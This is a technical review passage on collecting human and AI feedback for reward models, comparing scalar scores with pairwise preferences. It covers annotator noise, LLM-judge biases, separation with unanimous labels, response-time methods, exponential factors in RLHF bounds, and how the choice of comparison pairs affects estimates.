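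Researchers can correct for personal scales by standardising, which means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This works well if each rater has scored many items and the mix of items is similar across raters. It works badly if one rater got mostly good items, because the correction then treats real quality as leniency.

Standardising also doesn't help if a rater's offset changes over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analyses data from 50 people who gave continuous scores while watching an agent learn to play simple video games. People often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, especially in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for trying things early on and later expect it to reach the goal. Their plots show the inconsistency clearly, but carelessness could produce much the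 same pattern.

To address this, they compare scores only within short windows of ten consecutive clips, or about five seconds of feedback, which gives 45 pairs per window. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Converting scores to pairs can't add information, since the 45 pairs come from only ten scores, but the short windows avoid comparisons between moments when the person may have had different standards. Reward models trained on these pairs led to better policies than models trained directly on the scores, at least for people who gave good feedback. When the feedback was poorer, combining many people's reward models by a vote worked better.

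### Translations and paintings

The main early evidence against preferences comes from Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They machine-translated German text from TED talks into English. Sixteen students scored 800 of these translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between raters was almost the same for scores (0.231) and preferences (0.239). Standardising each rater's scores raised agreement on scores to 0.282, but preferences can't be corrected this way.

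The students judged some translations twice, which measured how consistent they were with themselves. They were more consistent when comparing translations (0.509) than when scoring them (0.401), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier than scoring. When comparing, they mainly struggled to choose between two similar translations or two similarly bad ones.

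Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback. The model trained on scores predicted translation quality better, with a rank correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on preferences. It also improved the translation system more, raising its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1. The preference-based model raised it to 27.8.

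This result does not show that people's scores were less noisy. The same gap appeared when the researchers replaced the human answers with an automatic quality measure, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.13. The score-based model also had twice as many labelled examples, 800 translations against 400 pairs. With so little data, the extra detail in each score may have mattered more than the noise.

A more recent study of translation helps to separate the effect of seeing two items from the effect of giving a choice instead of a number. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply said which of two was better and whether it was much better.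 For the first two methods, the number and severity of the errors determined a numeric score. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. Agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was:

| Language pair | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Simple ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

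Ranking was hardly more reliable than marking errors one translation at a time, although it cost about a third less. Annotators agreed most when they saw both translations and marked every error. At least in this setting, seeing both translations helped more than replacing scores with a choice. When the same error occurred in two Chinese-to-English translations, annotators marked it in the same place 68% of the time if they saw the translations together, and 27% of the time if they saw them separately.

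Preferences had a clearer advantage in the paintings study. The same experts rated and compared the same 150 paintings for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into preferences and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same endpoints as alpha. Kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42% of direct comparisons but only 29% of converted ones. As with the Mechanical Turk tasks, each converted preference came from one person's ratings, so any constant offset in those ratings had already cancelled. However, the experts rated all the paintings before comparing any, and this familiarity may have helped the comparisons.

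The preferences took about 108 hours to collect and the ratings about 7, largely because each expert compared 612 pairs but rated only 50 paintings. Each comparison was fairly quick, with experts' median times ranging from 21 to 28 seconds per pair, against 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. One expert's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the whole panel's ratings, and three experts' ratings at 0.91. Those three experts would have needed about an hour and a half in total for their ratings, while one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons. Fewer pairs would probably have been enough, since in a trial with an AI model's judgements, adding more pairs brought little gain well before 612. Even so, comparisons may not have an advantage per hour of expert time, despite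 their clear advantage per answer.

### Asking how much better

An annotator can also compare two items and say how much better the winner is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used a slider for this in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. One end means a strong preference for the first robot movement, the other end means a strong preference for the second, and the middle means no preference. The offset still cancels because the same person judges both movements. People may differ in how far they push the slider for the same reward gap, so the learning method estimates each person's slider use separately.

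In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a plain choice that also allowed "about equal". They measured how closely the learned reward weights matched the direction of the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 queries chosen to be informative, the slider reached 0.86 and plain choices reached 0.77. With random queries, the figures were 0.75 and 0.64. However, the simulated users' slider positions had a noise level of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, lower than the 0.35 the researchers used for real users, based on pilot trials.

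They also ran two studies with 18 and 14 people, who taught a robot how they wanted it to serve a drink. After ten slider answers, the learned reward predicted a person's further answers better than it did after ten plain choices. Since those further answers were also slider positions, the test may have favoured the slider. Participants found plain choices easier, and their ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two methods.

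These results support graded comparisons over plain ones, as one would expect if people can judge the size of a difference at all. They do not show that scoring items separately is better than comparing them.

### AI annotators

Language models now supply many of the judgements that developers use to rank answers and train reward models. Fatigue doesn't affect them, but their scores can still conflict with their comparisons.

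Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 59.8% of pairs tied. With direct comparison, only 3.9% tied. With ties counted as half right, scoring matched the dataset's reference labels for the better answer 60.5% of the time, and direct comparison matched them 80.6% of the time.

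Most of this difference comes from the ties. When the scores differed, they agreed with the reference labels 75% of the time, not far below the 81% for comparisons. When the model saw tied answers together, it chose correctly in 78.5% of the pairs for which the labels gave a winner. Landesberg also found that the benefit was less consistent when the task was to pick the best of four answers, so the figures for pairs may not apply to longer lists.

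Decisive comparisons are not always reliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to judge 29 closely matched pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against that pair's majority verdict. The models often chose a winner even when their average scores for the two answers were almost the same. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that forced choices exaggerate weak differences. But Landesberg's tied pairs suggest that comparisons can also pick up real differences that scores miss, so nearly equal scores do not prove that two answers are equally good.

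GPT-4o-mini, one of the models Yagubyan tested, also favoured the answer presented first, which won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions. Repeating a query reduces random variation. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 trials matched the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability, on average. Repetition does not remove position bias, so developers usually present the answers in both orders and combine the verdicts. According to earlier work reviewed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), comparisons tend to agree better with human judgements, but length and tone sway both people and AI models more easily when they compare answers. Separate scores are more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the judge.

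Reward models for robots show a similar advantage for comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the best model with four billion parameters had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.55 when comparing and 0.42 when scoring. Every other model tested also did better when comparing.

*AIR* (2025), by contrast, provides evidence in favor of scores. Its experiments used AI annotators to label answers and then trained language models on the resulting preferences. The best results came from scoring each answer separately with a simple prompt and turning the scores into pairs. These results measure how useful the labels were for training, not how often they agree with people. Labels that agree less with people overall may still train a better model, for example if the pairs with large score differences are especially reliable.

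### Noise per hour

The time a label takes can matter as much as its noise. Christiano and colleagues' annotators needed only a few seconds to compare two short robot clips, but in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to compare two long responses to a difficult question. Most of that time goes into reading, and a person who scores a single answer has half as much to read.

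If a comparison takes twice as long as a score, people give half as many preferences in the same time, which doubles the variance of the reward estimates from preferences. The break-even noise level for scores then rises from 1 to 1.41 Bradley-Terry units for two nearly equal items, and from 1.41 to 2 for many items.

Preferences are therefore the better choice for short items that people can consider together, especially when many people each judge only a few items. They also work well when raters' standards shift over time or when items differ by less than one step on the rating scale. Scores become competitive when items take long to read and each rater judges enough of them for standardising their scores to work. Defining each score clearly also helps, because raters then have less room to apply their own scales.

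Scores are also necessary when the level itself matters, because adding a constant to the reward of every item in a group doesn't change the preferences if nobody compares that group with other items. Zhao and colleagues had no comparisons between flower paintings and landscapes, so preferences alone could not put the two on a common scale. They took the order of the paintings from the comparisons and fixed the scale using a few paintings whose expert ratings agreed closely. Two methods of fitting the preferences gave final scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with these anchors, and 0.28 points without them.

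For language models, collecting both scores and comparisons may add little work, because the annotator has already read the answers. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators first scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then said which was better and whether it was much or only slightly better. A developer unsure which format to use can run a small trial that collects both. Repeating some queries later shows how much each person's answers vary, and giving some of the same items to different annotators shows how much their scales differ.

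## What happens when one option is clearly better?

If one item is much better than the other, nearly every annotator picks it, and another vote for it adds little to the estimate of how much better it is. Pairwise preferences therefore measure large reward gaps much less precisely than small ones, and they compare best with scalar scores when the two items are close in quality. If all the annotators agree, their choices put no upper limit on the gap.

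### How quickly the information disappears

As derived earlier, $N$ preferences estimate a gap with a variance of about $1/(N\,p(1-p))$. In terms of the true gap $g$, this is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{e^{g}+2+e^{-g}}{N}.$$

For large gaps the first term dominates, and each additional unit of reward gap multiplies the variance by about 2.7.

| True gap | Better option wins | Variance of estimated gap | Preferences needed for a standard deviation of 0.2 | Score noise $s$ at which scores are equally precise |
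|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4/N | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5/N | 240 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57/N | 1,400 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405/N | 10,100 | 10.1 |

The estimated reward gap depends on how often the worse option wins. At a gap of 4 it wins about 18 times in a thousand, and at a gap of 6 about 2.5 times in a thousand. A hundred comparisons typically include a couple of wins for the worse option at a gap of 4 and none at a gap of 6, which is very little evidence for telling the two gaps apart.

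The variance from scores is $4s^2/N$ whatever the gap, provided that the noise in a score doesn't depend on the item, as Shah and colleagues assume in their model of scoring. At a gap of 6, preferences would be more precise only if a single score had a noise of more than ten units, which is larger than the gap itself. (Real rating scales have ends, so scores can also miss large differences. Two excellent answers may both get 10 out of 10.)

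Shah and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on the size of the rewards in their theorems. They prove that without a limit, even the best estimator has infinite worst-case error. With a limit, the constant in their upper bound still depends heavily on that limit. For the Bradley-Terry model, raising the largest possible gap from 2 to 6 multiplies the constant by about 1,800. The bound is pessimistic, since the variance in the table rises only 43-fold, but it helps to explain why errors can be very large despite a 1/n rate.

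A researcher can sometimes reduce the variance by using an intermediate item. Suppose A is better than B by 6, and M lies halfway between them. Splitting N queries evenly between A against M and M against B gives a variance of about 89/N for the gap between A and B, compared with 405/N for comparing them directly.

### When every answer is the same

With so few upsets, the variance formula itself becomes unreliable. If the true gap is 4, a dataset of 100 comparisons gives the following maximum-likelihood estimates:

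| Upsets | Chance | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | infinite |
| 1 | 30% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 16% | 3.5 |
| 4 or more | 11% | 3.2 or less |

A single annotator's slip can thus change the estimate from infinite to 4.6. If the true gap is 6, all 100 answers agree in 78% of datasets. In the other 22%, at least one answer favors the worse option, so the estimate is at most 4.6. No dataset of this size gives an estimate near 6. The chance of complete agreement falls below 5% only after about 1,200 comparisons.

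Statisticians call this problem separation. If all $N$ annotators choose A, the log-likelihood of an estimated gap $\hat g$ is

$$-N\ln\bigl(1+e^{-\hat g}\bigr),$$

which keeps rising as $\hat g$ grows and never reaches a maximum. Software will nevertheless return a finite number, which depends on how the researcher trained the model.

When the answers are unanimous, the fitted gap depends partly on regularisation and the length of training. If the researcher adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\hat g^2$ to the average loss, the fitted gap is 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$, 5.2 for $\lambda = 0.001$ and 7.2 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Each step of gradient descent increases the gap in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer, which soon becomes tiny. Starting from zero with a step size of 1 and no penalty, the fitted gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after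 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Given unanimous answers, all these numbers would be the same whether the true gap was 5 or 50.

The size of the fitted gap can affect the policy. When a language model is trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{\hat g/\beta}$, where $\hat g$ is the fitted gap and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds by about 100, and a gap of 6.9 by about 1,000. Two developers with identical preferences could therefore end up with noticeably different policies because one trained the reward model for longer.

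In a reward model with shared weights, separation happens whenever some setting of the weights ranks the chosen item above the rejected one in every comparison, even if no two people judged the same pair. Doubling those weights doubles every reward gap and improves the fit. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that, with fixed features and $k$ weights, a perfect fit to fewer than $2k$ comparisons is more likely than not, even if annotators choose by tossing a coin. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that threshold is about 8,000 comparisons. A network that also learns its features can fit more. Additional comparisons remove separation only when the model can no longer fit every answer perfectly.

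### Simulated labellers that never err

Researchers often replace human annotators with a program that always picks the item with the higher true reward for the task. This makes experiments cheap and easy to repeat. It also guarantees separation, as long as the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true order.

Error-free choices reveal the order of separate items but not the distances between them, however many queries there are. True rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same answers as 1, 2 and 300. The regularisation, the network and the length of training determine the sizes of the fitted gaps.

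In control tasks, the order can reveal more than this because the reward for a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps. A clip with one excellent and one poor step beats a clip with two mediocre steps only if the gap between excellent and mediocre is larger than the gap between mediocre and poor. Many such comparisons can narrow down the ratios between gaps, but they cannot determine the overall scale, since multiplying every reward by ten changes none of the answers. Christiano and colleagues set the scale by convention, rescaling the reward model's output to a constant standard deviation.

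When the labeller makes no errors, repeating the same queries gives the same answers, so all the variation comes from which queries the researcher drew and from the training. The usual variance formula does not apply, because it relies on noise in the answers. Several reward models trained on these answers may rank every item identically but still differ in the reward gaps they assign between items. Unless the researcher rescales their outputs first, these differences can stay large however many queries are added.

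### Why a less consistent annotator can be more informative

If errors reveal the size of a gap, an annotator who makes some errors should be more useful for measuring it than one who makes none. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) analyses this by giving each annotator a rationality parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight above) and assuming that the annotator prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta g)$. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with an infinite $\beta$ never errs.

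The variance of the estimated gap is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\beta^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

A higher $\beta$ has two opposite effects. It makes choices respond more strongly to the gap, which reduces the variance, but it also pushes $p$ towards 1, which increases it. The variance is lowest when $\beta g$ is about 2.4, so the most informative annotator picks the worse item about 8% of the time. For a gap of 4, this means $\beta = 0.6$:

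- $\beta = 0.2$ gives a variance of 117/N.
- $\beta = 0.6$ gives 36/N.
- $\beta = 1$ gives 57/N.
- $\beta = 2$ gives 746/N.

The best $\beta$ depends on the gap, so no annotator is the most informative for every pair. Barnett and colleagues therefore choose an annotator for each query by calculating whose answer should most improve the current estimate. In their experiments this worked better than always asking the most consistent person. They also prove that the estimate converges to the true reward if the queries are random and every annotator has a positive, finite $\beta$.

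*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the size of a gap affects a decision. A system recommends conferences to a reader who values application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, so its average value is 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, so its average is 5.6. The first is better, but the reader's ranking of the three kinds of paper isn't enough to show this. If benchmark papers were worth 7.5, the ranking would be the same but the second conference would be better.

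The system can ask three professors, whose $\beta$ values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The third almost never errs, so the system can learn only the order from that professor's answers. The second errs often enough for the system to learn the sizes of the gaps, but is so close to guessing that estimating the gap between application and benchmark papers with a standard deviation of 1 would take about 40,000 answers. With a professor whose $\beta$ is 0.8, it would take only about 20. Moderate inconsistency therefore helps the system estimate the gaps, but a large amount is nearly as unhelpful as none.

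All this requires knowing $\beta$. Barnett and colleagues assume that the system knows it in advance, and Freedman and colleagues estimate it from preference data. Without outside information about $\beta$, a careful annotator judging a small gap can look the same as a careless one judging a large gap. A more consistent annotator is better when the two items are close, or when the system only needs to know which one is better.

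### Using the time people take to choose

People usually decide quickly when one option is clearly better and hesitate when the two are close. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this difference in timing to recover some of the information lost when only the choices are recorded.

They begin with the variance from choices alone, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. If $X$ is the difference between the features of the two items and $\theta$ is the list of true weights, the estimated weights have approximately the variance

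$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\,4\,\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma(2\theta^{\top}X)\,\sigma(-2\theta^{\top}X)\,XX^{\top}\bigr]\Bigr]^{-1}.$$

Their logistic function contains a factor of 2, so the chance of preferring the first item is $1/(1+e^{-2r})$, where $r$ is the reward gap between the two items. A gap of $r$ in their units is therefore a Bradley-Terry gap of $2r$. Converting the weights to Bradley-Terry units doubles them and multiplies their variance by four. This cancels the 4 in the formula and leaves the inverse Fisher matrix for ordinary preferences.

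The product of the two $\sigma$ terms is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. If all the pairs are lopsided, the variance can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The growth is slower if the dataset also contains plenty of close pairs, because these continue to provide information. For pairs spread smoothly over small and large gaps, the variance grows at most roughly as the cube of the reward size.

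Sawarni and colleagues incorporate response times using drift diffusion, a standard model from psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap $r$, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses the first item if the total reaches $+1$ and the second if it reaches $-1$. The response time is how long the total takes to reach either value.

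After conversion, the choice probabilities in this model are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. If choosing the first item counts as $+1$ and choosing the second as $-1$, the average choice is $\tanh(r)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. The average time is $\tanh(r)/r$, so dividing the average choice by the average time gives $r$.

For a single pair, their result for the combined method reduces to a variance of $2g/(N\tanh(g/2))$ in Bradley-Terry units:

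| Bradley-Terry gap | Gap in Sawarni and colleagues' units | Average decision time | Variance, choices only | Variance, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4/N | 4/N |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 9.5/N | 5.3/N |
| 4 | 2 | 0.48 | 57/N | 8.3/N |
| 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 405/N | 12.1/N |

As the gap widens from 4 to 6, the better option's share of the choices barely changes, but the average decision time falls by almost a third. As a result, the variance grows only in proportion to the gap. The estimate also stays finite when all the annotators agree, because it then equals one divided by the average time.

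In a real dataset most pairs appear only once, so nobody can average the times for each pair. Sawarni and colleagues' method first fits a rough reward model and a model of the expected times. It then fits the final reward model with a loss designed so that small errors in the first two models have hardly any effect on the result. (The technical term is Neyman-orthogonal. An error of 10% in the first stage has an effect of the order of 1%.)

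Three simulations compared reward estimates from choices alone with estimates that also used response times. In the first, which had linear rewards, the error from choices alone grew rapidly as the rewards became larger, and the error with response times was lower throughout. The estimates that used response times were also better in the second, where the true reward functions were small neural networks. The third used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times. Response times again reduced the error.

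One of the neural-network experiments varied how much evidence a simulated person needs before deciding. People who need more evidence choose more consistently, but estimates based on their choices alone were worse. As the required amount rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the mean squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone and from 9.3 to 10.1 with response times added. At 2.5, adding response times halved the squared error but reduced the reward lost by picking the wrong item by only 18%, probably because much of the error was in how much better one item was when it was already clear which was better.

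These experiments all simulated response times with the model that the method assumes, so they don't test how well it works with people. Real response times include reading and looking as well as deciding. Sawarni and colleagues subtract an allowance for this and prove that a small error in the allowance has little effect, but they note that in language tasks the right allowance may depend on the text. When annotators take seven minutes to compare two long answers, they spend most of that time reading and only a small part of it deciding. The method seems more promising for images and short clips.

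### The exponential factor in guarantees

Many theoretical guarantees for learning a policy from preferences contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) calls this factor $\kappa$ and defines it as the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over all pairs. If rewards range from −5 to 5, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The bound by Wang and colleagues, given earlier, contains a similar factor, $1/\alpha^2$, which is about 164,000 if the largest gap is 6.

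Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain how the factor can reflect a weakness in the way systems collect preferences. Some methods compare each new answer from the policy being trained with an answer from the original model. Suppose the original model's answer has a reward of 0, a good answer has 6 and an excellent one has 8. The good answer beats the original 99.75% of the time, and the excellent one beats it 99.97% of the time, so it takes thousands of these comparisons to tell the good answer from the excellent one. If annotators compare the two directly, the excellent answer wins 88% of the time, and a dozen comparisons are usually enough.

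The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, avoids lopsided comparisons by improving the opponent in stages:

1. The original model serves as the first opponent.
2. The system trains a policy to beat the current opponent as often as possible. In every comparison, one answer comes from the policy and the other from the opponent. A bonus encourages the policy to try answers that might have a high chance of winning.
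3. The trained policy becomes the next opponent, and step 2 repeats.

If the opponent is far from the best policy, a policy that beats it almost every time must be better by at least a fixed amount. The number of stages therefore needs to be only about as large as the reward range, $R_{\max}$. By the last stage, the opponent is good enough that small differences in win rate correspond to small differences in reward.

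Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best with a number of preferences of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. Earlier researchers had suspected that the exponential factor might be unavoidable, and this result shows that it isn't.

For realistic reward ranges, however, the new bound is not necessarily smaller. At a range of 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million, while $e^{R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000. The exponential is larger only when the range exceeds about 21, where the best answer would lose to the worst about once in two billion comparisons. These figures ignore constants, and both bounds describe the worst case, so they don't predict how many preferences either kind of method needs in practice.

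An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports their explanation more directly. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in several rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. In one version, both answers in each pair came from the current policy. In the other, one of the two came from the original model instead. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 in the first version, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. (The paper's ablation table appears to swap the two final rewards, judging by its main results and discussion.) The win rates against the original model were much closer, at 91% and 89%. Once a policy beats the original nearly every time, its win rate no longer measures further progress well.

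The full algorithm, SE-POPO, had a smaller advantage. After three rounds, its win rate on new prompts was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a standard method that samples both answers from the current policy. The researchers used a simplified version of the bonus because the original was too slow to compute.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some earlier exploration methods can be inefficient, so the problem isn't only loose analysis. It proposes an alternative with no exponential factor, but the total reward lost during learning grows faster with the number of rounds $T$, as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss grows as $T^{2/3}$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this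 faster growth to the trade-off between maximising the reward and the strength of the penalty.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep the $\sqrt T$ rate. In every round, their algorithm picks two options that both seem good but whose reward gap is still uncertain. As it learns, it compares good options mostly with each other, so the gaps become small and each preference carries close to the maximum information. For linear rewards with $d$ features, the total reward lost is of order

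$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term has the same form as when the system observes rewards directly, and on this basis they conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

The second term still contains the exponential factor. It doesn't grow with $\sqrt T$, but with ten features and rewards between −5 and 5, it stays larger than the first term for about five trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm performed much better than this suggests, losing less reward than most of the alternatives. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for choosing pairs and reach a similar result, again with an exponential factor in the term that matters less in the long run.

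Some exponential factors have causes other than lopsided preferences. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the guarantee for general preferences contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is one divided by the penalty weight. The factor appears because the best policy may give an answer up to $e^{\eta}$ times as often as the original model does. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so even the most lopsided pair is still informative, and methods that avoid such pairs would not necessarily remove the factor.

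The algorithms of Chen, Ben Yahmed, Zhang and their respective colleagues all need annotators to answer new queries during learning. The proofs also assume that the true reward function is among those the system considers. The main proof for SE-POPO further assumes that win probabilities are a weighted sum of known features. This is generally not true under the Bradley-Terry model, but an appendix extends the result to other cases.

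These methods find good policies without measuring large gaps accurately. Comparing an excellent answer with a terrible one still provides little information, and the algorithms succeed by making fewer such comparisons. They can't improve a fixed dataset in which most pairs are lopsided. A developer with such a dataset who needs to know how large the gaps are has to collect comparisons between more closely matched answers or ask for scores.

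## How much does it matter which pairs are compared?

Comparisons between closely matched items are the most informative, but the precision of a reward estimate also depends on how the comparisons connect the items. Most pairs are never compared directly, so the difference between their rewards has to be estimated through a series of other comparisons, whose errors add up. With the same number of equally informative queries, a poor choice of pairs can make the variance of an estimated difference ten times larger, or even infinite. This section covers only the case where the researcher chooses all the pairs before collecting any answers.

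### Eleven items and a thousand comparisons

A comparison graph has items as nodes and a link between each pair that someone compared. Suppose there are 11 items with nearly equal rewards, and we can make 1,000 comparisons to estimate the reward gap between item 1 and item 11.

One option is a chain, in which annotators compare item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3, and so on. Each of the ten neighbouring pairs gets 100 comparisons. For nearly equal items, $N$ comparisons give a variance of $4/N$, so the estimated gap between neighbours has a variance of 0.04. The estimated gap between the ends is the sum of these ten estimates. Their errors are independent, so the variances add up to 0.40.

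Another option is to spread the comparisons over all 55 pairs, with about 18 for each. The direct comparisons of items 1 and 11 would give a variance of only 0.22 by themselves. But there are also nine detours, each through one other item, with a variance of 0.44. When independent estimates are weighted by their precision (one divided by the variance), the precisions add up:

$$\frac{1}{0.22}+\frac{9}{0.44}\approx 25$$

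The combined variance is 1/25, or 0.04. The chain would need 10,000 comparisons to match this.

If annotators compare items 1 to 6 only with each other, and items 7 to 11 only with each other, the graph has two unconnected parts. Each part then has its own free constant, as each prompt does in language-model data, so even a million more comparisons within the parts would provide no information about the gap between them. Any gap that a trained reward model outputs between the parts is an arbitrary result of training.

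Extra comparisons can also be nearly useless in a connected graph. If the researcher adds 1,000 comparisons to the chain but puts them all on the link between items 1 and 2, the variance between the ends falls only from 0.40 to 0.36. Spreading them evenly over the chain would reduce it to 0.20.

Scalar scores don't have this problem, because each score measures an item directly rather than through links to other items. With 1,000 scores, the variance of every gap is $0.022s^2$, where $s$ is the noise of a single score in Bradley-Terry units. Scores therefore give lower variance than the all-pairs design when $s$ is below 1.35, and lower variance than the chain for the end-to-end gap when $s$ is below 4.3.

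### Resistance and the Laplacian

The same arithmetic describes electrical circuits. Each link corresponds to a resistor whose resistance is the variance that its own comparisons would give, $1/(m\,p(1-p))$ for $m$ comparisons. Resistances in a row add up, and parallel routes lower the total. Han and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently well-connected and balanced graph, the variance of an estimated gap is approximately the circuit's total resistance between the two items. Adding a link never increases the resistance between any two items, so in this theory extra comparisons never make a gap less certain.

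Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected graph where annotators compare each pair at most once, the resistance between two items depends mainly on how many comparisons each item takes part in. For nearly equal rewards, the variance of the gap between items $i$ and $j$ is about $4/n_i + 4/n_j$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are their numbers of comparisons. An item with only ten comparisons therefore adds about 0.4 to the variance of every gap that involves it, however large the rest of the dataset is.

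Shah and colleagues describe the graph by a matrix called the Laplacian:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The list $x_i$ has one entry per item, with 1 for the first item in comparison $i$, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. If $e$ lists the errors in the estimated rewards, then $e^{\top}Le$ is the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps between items that annotators compared. Some large errors hardly affect this average. In the chain, if the error rises by 0.1 from each item to the next, the estimated gap between the two ends is wrong by 1, but the gap between any compared pair is wrong by only 0.1, so the annotators' answers provide little evidence against these estimates.

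The eigenvalues of $L$ measure how strongly the comparisons constrain different patterns of error. The smallest is always zero, because raising all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. The second smallest, $\lambda_2$, measures how strongly the comparisons constrain the least constrained of the remaining patterns. It is zero exactly when the graph has unlinked parts. For $d$ items, Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error of maximum likelihood is at most of order $d/(\lambda_2 n)$.

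### Good and bad shapes

The table gives their results for four graphs, with the comparisons spread evenly over the links. The last column is the total variance, calculated from the resistance formula, for 11 nearly equal items and 1,000 comparisons.

| Graph | Links | Order of the total squared error | Total variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | every pair | $d^2/n$ | 0.20 |
| Star | one item with each of the others | $d^2/n$ | 0.36 |
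| Barbell | every pair within two groups, and one link between the groups | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ | 0.54 |
| Path (chain) | each item with the next | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ | 0.80 |

Doubling the number of items multiplies the error by four for the complete graph and the star, but by at least eight for the path and the barbell.

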